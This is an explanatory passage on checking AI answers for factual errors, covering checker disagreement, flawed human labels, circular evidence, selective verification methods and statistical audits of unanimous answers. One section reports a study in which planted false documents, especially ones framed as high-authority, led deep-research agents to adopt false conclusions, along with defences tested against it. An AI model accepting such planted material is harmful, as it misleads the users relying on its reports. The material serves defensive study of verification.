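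### How far to trust the verdicts

Two checkers can give very different error rates for the same text. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) tested 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a service that searches and summarises Reddit discussions. They used two models to check whether Reddit comments supported each claim: MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task, and GPT-4o mini with a prompt.

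MiniCheck marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, and GPT-4o mini marked 11.0%. Both checkers marked the same 8.7% of claims, and at least one marked 31.1%. They agreed on 77.6% of the claims, but two unrelated checkers with the same rates would agree on about 67% by chance. The true share of unsupported claims could lie outside the range from 8.7% to 31.1%, since both checkers can make the same mistake.

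Comparisons between subjects may be more reliable than absolute rates. Both checkers found the highest rate of unsupported claims in answers about finance, but MiniCheck put it at 37.5% and GPT-4o mini at 13.5%. A published error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which checker produced it and how often that checker agrees with people.

Human labels are not a perfect standard either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports on topics from their own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known correct labels among the others. Four fifths of the hidden claims contained a deliberate error, such as a reversed cause or a conclusion applied too broadly. The rest were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported.

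Working alone, the experts labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They missed between about a quarter and about half of the altered claims, depending on how many accurate claims they got wrong. The researchers had designed the errors to resemble those of real systems, which made them harder to spot than random changes.

The experts did much better when they reviewed arguments. In each of four rounds, an AI agent challenged labels it disagreed with and gave its evidence, and an expert decided which side had the better case. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Part of this gain comes from the agents, which improved from round to round. The procedure misses mistakes that the expert and the agent share, because nobody reviews a label unless they disagree about it.

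If some of the reference labels are wrong, a checker's measured accuracy is misleading, because the checker loses points for correct judgments and gains points for repeating the annotators' mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore publish the reasoning behind each label so that others can challenge it.

### When the sources share the model's error

A checker that reads every source correctly will still confirm a false claim if the sources repeat it. This is the most serious objection to external verification, because models learn from text much like the text that a search returns. A model may learn a misconception that is common on the web and repeat it in every sample. A search may then return the same kind of page the model learned it from, in which case the supporting evidence is not independent of the answer.

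Ranking systems can make this worse by favouring what is popular. Goyal and colleagues submitted 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers three times each and compared the comments it selected with others in the same discussions. The typical selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its discussion, compared with 45% for the typical unselected comment. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected.

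Earlier experiments cited in the study found that early votes influence later ones, so votes are not all independent judgements, and a comment can become prominent partly because it was posted first. The selected comments typically appeared 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the others. The study shows how a summary can wrongly present prominent comments as the consensus, though it doesn't show that popular comments were less accurate.

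Copied reports can similarly make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose each news site is three times as likely to report a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. Reports from three sites that investigated independently multiply the odds that the claim is true by 27 (3 × 3 × 3). If two of the sites copied the third, the three reports multiply the odds by only 3. A checker that counts pages will treat both cases the same.

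Pages written by language models can make the evidence circular. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5 mini write encyclopedia articles from memory, and Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted many of the claims in them. If someone published these articles on an ordinary website, a later search could return them as support for claims that no independent source backs. Checking against pages written by a different model only partly solves this problem, because models often make the same mistakes.

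People can also plant false documents. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how easily this misleads research agents. They chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and added false documents supporting it to the search results, without publishing anything online. They tested two open-source systems, each with three language models. Without a false document, none of the final reports adopted the false conclusion. With one false document, an average of 54.7% did. Adding up to four more had little effect.

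The researchers kept only documents that five models with web search had all identified as misleading. Three of those models also powered the research agents, yet the agents failed when the same documents appeared among many others during a long task. The 54.7% applies only when a false document is among the available sources, and the experiment doesn't show how often that happens on the real web.

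### Source ranking, tracing and counter-evidence

Giving more weight to reliable publishers protects against weak sources but makes convincing imitations more dangerous. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, an average of 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the documents were presented as coming from a high-authority institution, compared with 46.2% for a low-authority one. For Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, the figures were 54% and 8%.

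The ranking should therefore depend on who published a page, not on the page's description of itself. The list of approved web domains that Niwa and colleagues used works this way, because a domain is hard to fake. Such a list can still exclude a good source, and an approved site may host outdated pages. A reader also can't tell from the list whether two approved sites relied on the same report.

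Tracing a claim to its original source can reveal that dependence. If ten articles lead back to one press release, they count as one source, and the checker can read the release itself. Tracing also catches details that changed along the way, as in the SimpleQA example. But the original may also be wrong. Huang and colleagues warn that a cited paper can be outdated, disputed or chosen selectively, so a claim can match its source and still conflict with the wider literature. A checker also has to use what it learns. The model in Pavlíček and colleagues' system identified four stories as coming from satirical or fabricated news sites and still didn't reject them.

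A third response is to search for evidence against the claim. For the answer about ambulance fees in Japan, a checker might search for both "ambulance fee" and "free ambulance", then compare the official pages each search returns. A search that uses only the claim's wording is more likely to find pages that repeat it. Searching for counter-evidence helps only if someone has published it, and a false story may spread for some time before anyone writes a correction.

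Zhu and colleagues tested two defences that use some of these ideas. One was an instruction to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence confirmed it. The other was a second agent that searched again and checked the finished report claim by claim. The table gives the range of results for one of the open-source systems with three language models:

| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
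|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Claim-by-claim check | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Each defence helped, but none was reliable, and for one model the combination worked less well than either alone. The second agent searched the same documents, including the false ones, so it could find those again and accept them. A second check is more useful when it draws on different sources from the first.

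### Claims that no source settles

Searching cannot settle some claims. No source can confirm or refute a prediction until the event happens, and a private conversation may have no record. Experts may disagree about the effects of a policy, or the only available study may be too weak to give an answer. The checker should then report that the claim remains open and, if it is disputed, describe the conflicting evidence.

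Benchmarks give little information about how well checkers handle these cases, because benchmark creators often remove them. Cheng and colleagues discarded questions from their closed-book set if annotators found conflicting information, unless a simple correction could fix the question. They limited the search set to questions with a single answer unlikely to change within five years. This makes grading fair, but the scores cover only questions that sources can settle.

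Systems do badly on open claims when benchmarks include them. AVeriTeC has separate labels for claims with too little evidence and claims with conflicting evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in a recent competition on this dataset scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either group. In their own test, a single search of the full collections gave the right verdict for only one of the six claims with conflicting evidence.

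Obscure facts are also hard to check because a source may exist but be difficult to find. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, and about some they had invented. The models usually declined to answer about the invented works but often gave false details about the real ones. The researchers suggest that the training text contains a little information about a real but obscure work, enough to encourage a guess but not enough to get it right. A checker may find only one page on such a subject, in which case it can't compare independent sources.

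Questions about personal experience may have no single answer. When people ask on Reddit whether it is ever worth returning to a former employer, the replies differ because people have had different experiences. Goyal and colleagues found that first-person words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the comments that Reddit Answers quoted, but only 0.06% of the answers it wrote from them. Without those words, one person's experience can read like a general fact, and a checker may mark it as supported because it matches the comment.

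## Deciding which answers to check

Checking an answer can cost far more than writing it. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), cheap models such as Grok-4.1-Fast wrote a misinformation article for about 0.1 cents, while checking each one with an automatic fact-checker cost more than 20 cents. Across all the models in the test, web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost. Many systems therefore search only when the model's confidence seems low. This catches many errors cheaply, but it can miss errors that the model repeats in every sample, because its confidence in those usually seems high. Finding them requires checking some high-confidence answers too.

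### Searching only when the model is unsure

*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets the checking model decide when to search. The model receives one claim and either gives a verdict immediately or writes a search query. If it searches, the results go into its next prompt and it chooses again, up to a fixed number of searches.

This made checking much cheaper. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE spent $0.34 on 559 claims, compared with $3.36 for SAFE, which always searches. Xie and colleagues conclude that FIRE performs about as well as other methods or slightly better. But it usually caught fewer false claims than SAFE:

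| False claims caught | SAFE | FIRE | FIRE without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA, GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | 54% |
| FacTool-QA, GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 59% | 48% |
| FELM-WK, GPT-4o | 60% | 54% | 55% |
| FELM-WK, GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 44% | 36% |
| BingCheck, GPT-4o | 60% | 67% | 64% |
| BingCheck, GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 67% | 57% |

With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE made up for this by rejecting fewer true claims. The sets contain only 42 to 85 false claims each, so most of the differences are uncertain. On another set of 631 claims, Xie and colleagues tested requiring at least one search per claim, but kept the cheaper setting without that requirement. Requiring a search raised the share of false claims caught from 74% to 78%, but it lowered the share of true claims accepted from 84% to 81% and nearly doubled the search cost.

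When a model can look up only a few passages, its confidence is a good guide to which questions should get them. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) tested when a model should look something up before answering a question. With a limit of half a passage per question on average, giving passages to the least confident answers raised accuracy by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points over the best policy that ignored confidence. Skipping retrieval can also protect right answers. Qwen3-32B answered 68.2% of one set of trivia questions correctly from memory, but only 61.6% after reading five Wikipedia passages, because it often switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

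The same approach misses errors that the model is confident about. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a small Qwen model's accuracy on trivia questions rose by 9.1 points when documents were retrieved for the 25% of questions it was least confident about, and by 17.8 points when they were retrieved for every question. Almost half the gain therefore came from the other 75%, on which the model was more confident. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) drew five samples per question from systems that retrieve documents before answering. The samples showed no disagreement on 42% of one system's wrong answers and 59% of another's, so a rule that checks only when samples disagree would miss all of these errors.

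Liu proposes a series of checks that starts with token entropy, which takes the least compute, and runs the later checks only if the model seems uncertain. On grade-school mathematics, keeping the half of the answers with the lowest token entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, token entropy had an AUROC of only 0.52, so the first check would let through many errors of the kind that a model repeats across samples.

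### Certainty and consistency in PCC

Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, replaced FIRE's informal judgement of confidence with two scores. Their method, PCC, first asks the checking model whether a claim is true or false and reads the probabilities of its possible replies. Certainty is

τ = |p(true) − p(false)|

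where each probability adds up all the tokens that express that verdict. If "true" has a probability of 0.70 and "false" 0.25, τ is 0.45. There is one exception: if the two most probable tokens express the same verdict, τ is set to 1. This can exaggerate certainty. With probabilities of 0.35 for "True", 0.33 for "true" and 0.32 for "False", the difference is only 0.36, but the score is 1.

For the second score, the model writes K explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and K on the assumption that it is false. A small entailment model estimates the probability φ that each pair of opposing explanations contradict each other. Consistency is

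γ = 1 − (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ φ(rᵢ⁺, rⱼ⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are explanations from the two sides. Suppose the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that knows better will name Canberra even when told to assume that the claim is true, so the explanations agree and γ is high. A model that argues convincingly for both cities will get a low score.

Two thresholds divide claims into four cases:

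| | High consistency | Low consistency |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Give a verdict from memory | Search for evidence on the point where the explanations conflict most |
| Low certainty | Identify the missing information and search for it | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence after each round |

PCC did better than SAFE and FIRE in most tests. The table shows F₁ scores for false claims with GPT-4o. The F₁ score combines precision (the share of rejected claims that are false) and recall (the share of false claims that the method rejects).

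| F₁ for false claims | SAFE | FIRE | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| FELM-WK (general knowledge) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| HoVER (claims needing several facts) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

SciFact and HoVER contributed fewer than 200 claims each, so chance could explain the smaller gains. With GPT-4o-mini, PCC scored slightly below FIRE on false SciFact claims. Some of PCC's advantage may also come from its more thorough searches. But PCC still did better when Wang and colleagues gave it FIRE's search method, which suggests that its scores are a better guide to when to search.

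The scores can also guide what to search for. On claims with high certainty and low consistency, a targeted search for the point of conflict beat a general deep search on all three datasets. The paper's text favours deep search for claims with low certainty and high consistency, but in its table the targeted search did better on two of the three datasets.

### What PCC leaves unchecked

A claim with high certainty and high consistency never reaches the search step, and many self-consistent errors should be claims of this kind. If a model is strongly biased toward the false claim that ambulances in Japan charge a fee, it will probably give "true" a high probability and support the claim under both assumptions. PCC will then accept the claim without searching, as EAVer would.

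PCC's consistency score differs from plain resampling, which shows only whether the model repeats an answer when asked the same question. PCC has the model argue the other side. A model that always gives the same wrong answer might still write a good argument against it. The explanations would then contradict each other, which would trigger a search. PCC should catch some errors that resampling misses, though Wang and colleagues don't measure how many.

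Vague explanations can also produce a high score, because they contradict nothing. One of the paper's examples pairs the statement that people often mistake Sydney for the capital with the statement that Canberra is the capital. Wang and colleagues present this as weak consistency, but both statements can be true, so the formula should give the pair a high score.

The paper gives no error rate for the verdicts that PCC reaches without searching. The closest evidence is its calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a group of verdicts has an average confidence of 90% but only 60% are right, the gap is 0.30. With the two scores combined, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.33 on SciFact, 0.17 on FELM-WK and 0.30 on HoVER. These errors are large, though smaller than those from asking the model to state its confidence. They cover all claims, so the error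 could be larger or smaller for the claims that PCC judges without searching. Wang and colleagues could measure the error rate for those claims by checking a random sample of them.

### Comparing checking policies on 1,000 answers

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 120 of the 200 disputed answers and 80 of the 800 unanimous ones were wrong. With the same checker as before, which flags 85% of false claims and 5% of true ones, the expected results are:

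| Answers checked | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 chosen at random | 34 | 8 | 166 |
| The 200 disputed answers | 102 | 4 | 98 |
| All 1,000 | 170 | 40 | 30 |

Checking the 200 disputed answers catches three times as many errors as checking 200 at random, so they are the right place to start. But it catches only 51% of all errors, and even a perfect checker would catch only the 60% that are in disputed answers. Checking the other 800 answers catches 68 more errors, about one for every 12 checks, and wrongly flags 36 more correct answers.

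Checking only the disputed answers works less well as inconsistent errors become rarer. In the example's newer model, only 20 of 100 errors are inconsistent. Checking the disputed answers would catch 17 errors, while checking every answer would catch 85.

Checking more answers can also lower accuracy if the system rewrites answers automatically. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems was 1.06 points higher when only 3.0% of answers were verified than when all of them were. Selective verification also avoided changing right answers to wrong ones. A checker that only flags answers avoids this danger, but someone has to spend time reviewing them.

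### Stakes and checkability

The cost of a mistake should also influence which answers to check. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, s the share of errors that the checker catches, and L the loss that catching the error would prevent. Let c be the cost of a check, f the chance that the checker flags the answer, and h the cost of following up a flag. Checking is worthwhile when

p × s × L > c + f × h

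Suppose a check costs 20 cents and following up a flag costs $2. A disputed answer has a 60% chance of being wrong and a 53% chance of being flagged, so checking it pays if a mistake would cost more than about $2.50. A unanimous answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and a 13% chance of being flagged, so checking it pays if a mistake would cost more than about $5.40. Agreement between samples roughly doubles the threshold in this example, but a wrong dose or a false legal citation would cost far more than either amount, so such answers are worth checking even when every sample agrees.

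Some claims are also much cheaper to check than others. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), simple programs can check a citation for a fraction of a cent, while a single call to a language model costs about a hundred times as much. Agents that make several calls cost two to five times more than a single call, without a proportional gain. It makes sense to run cheap checks on every web address, citation and calculation, and save searches for claims that need them and that a source could settle.

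*HALLMARK* also finds that false alarms limit where language-model checkers are useful, because most of the answers they flag can be correct when errors are rare. It recommends using them where errors are common or a person reviews the flagged answers. In the example, 96% of flagged disputed answers are wrong, compared with 65% of flagged unanimous ones.

A system can also vary how thoroughly it checks an answer. *BudgetVerify* (2026) trained a program to choose between no check, a quick review and a check that solves the problem first, which takes more computation. On financial questions, the first checks improved accuracy a lot, and those that took more computation added progressively less.

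Denisov-Blanch and colleagues propose also checking an answer when a model predicts that most other models will agree. Models also agree on easy questions that they get right, so this signal is useful only on subjects where they often fail. The proposal still needs testing.

### Auditing unanimous answers

Checking a random sample of unanimous answers makes it possible to estimate how many are wrong without checking them all. The sample must be random, because checking only the answers that look doubtful would miss confident errors.

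If the user checks 100 of the 800 unanimous answers, about ten should be wrong and 90 right. The checker should flag 8.5 of the wrong ones and 4.5 of the right ones, or 13 in total. The flagged share, 13%, is higher than the true error rate of 10% because the 4.5 false alarms outnumber the 1.5 missed errors.

A standard formula from epidemiology, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, corrects for both. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of false claims that the checker flags, and a the share of true claims that it flags. The flagged share is

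f = s × e + a × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives

e = (f − a) / (s − a) = (0.13 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.10

A different sample of 100 answers would give a somewhat different result. If s and a are known exactly, the 95% margin of error is

w = 1.96 × √[f(1 − f)/n] / (s − a) = 1.96 × 0.0336 / 0.80 = 0.082

where n is the number of answers in the audit. The interval therefore runs from about 2% to 18%. This audit could show that unanimous answers contain errors, but it couldn't tell a rate of 5% from one of 15%.

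The same formula gives the sample size for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / [w² × (s − a)²]

The table uses an error rate of 10% and assumes that there are many more unanimous answers than the audit needs:

| Margin of error | Answers to audit with this checker | With a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 68 | 35 |
| 5 points | 272 | 139 |
| 3 points | 755 | 385 |
| 2 points | 1,698 | 865 |

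Halving the margin requires four times as many answers. The user doesn't know f in advance, but can estimate it from a small pilot.

### Uncertainty about the checker

In practice, s and a are also estimates, which come from running the checker on claims that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate. In the notation used here,

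variance of e = [f(1 − f)/n + e²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − e)²a(1 − a)/m₀] / (s − a)²

where m₁ is the number of labelled false claims and m₀ the number of labelled true ones. With 100 of each, the margin grows from 8.2 to 9.6 points. Auditing more answers reduces only the first term, so even an unlimited audit would leave a margin of 4.9 points.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, a, because most unanimous answers are right and a small change in a affects many of them. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels would use about 159 true claims and 41 false ones, which lowers the limit to about 4 points. They also adjust the estimates slightly for small samples. With 100 audited answers and 100 labelled claims of each kind, their interval is about 0.5% to 21%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*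 also advises caution, since Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly.

For a single audit, having people check the answers directly may be better. If their labels were reliable, labelling 200 unanimous answers would give a margin of about 4.2 points without any checker. Labels for the checker are more useful when the user can rely on the same labels for many audits. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none of the seven model judges they tested was accurate enough to beat direct human labelling with the same number of labels.

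The correction fails when a checker flags true and false claims at the same rate, because s − a is then 0. When s − a is small, minor errors in s or a cause large errors in the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case when comparing two models on biology questions. One judge was barely better than chance on Gemma 3's answers but more accurate on Qwen 2.5's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but a correction that used the same judge accuracy for both models put it 33 points behind.

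The same problem can affect an audit of unanimous answers. The formula works even if the labelled claims and the audited answers have different error rates, but s and a must be the same for both. Suppose, as before, that the checker catches 40% of repeated errors instead of 85%. If 10% of unanimous answers are wrong, it will flag about 8.5% of all unanimous answers. A user who applies the formula with s = 0.85 will estimate an error rate of 4.4%, less than half the true rate. The user can avoid this by labelling a random sample of the audited answers by hand, including ones that the checker accepted.

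### What an evaluator should report

The error rate among unanimous answers, given with its confidence interval and the number of answers audited, is the most useful figure for deciding whether to trust agreement. An AUROC for all answers can hide this rate. The evaluator should also report the share of all answers that are unanimous, since a low error rate helps little if few answers are unanimous.

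The report should also give the model version, the prompt, the number of samples, the temperature, any top-p or top-k limit and the maximum answer length. It should explain how the evaluator decided that two answers mean the same thing. In Liu's tests on TruthfulQA, the share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into one cluster depended heavily on the clustering method, and fell from 46% with three samples to 40% with ten. Error rates for "unanimous" answers are therefore hard to compare if the sampling settings or clustering methods differ.

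The evaluator should report the share of false claims the checker flags and the share of true claims it flags, because the correction needs both and can't be made from overall accuracy alone. Fiedler recommends giving both shares with confidence intervals, stating whether the result is corrected, and making a weaker claim when the checker is poor. The evaluator should also say whether a verdict of "not enough evidence" counts as a flag, since counting it changes both shares.

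These figures should come from claims like the ones in the audit. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that the best system on SciFact averaged an F₁ of 0.70 there but only 0.31 on climate claims from social media. A new model version also needs a new audit, because its unanimous answers may contain a different share of errors, and the checker may catch a different share of those errors.
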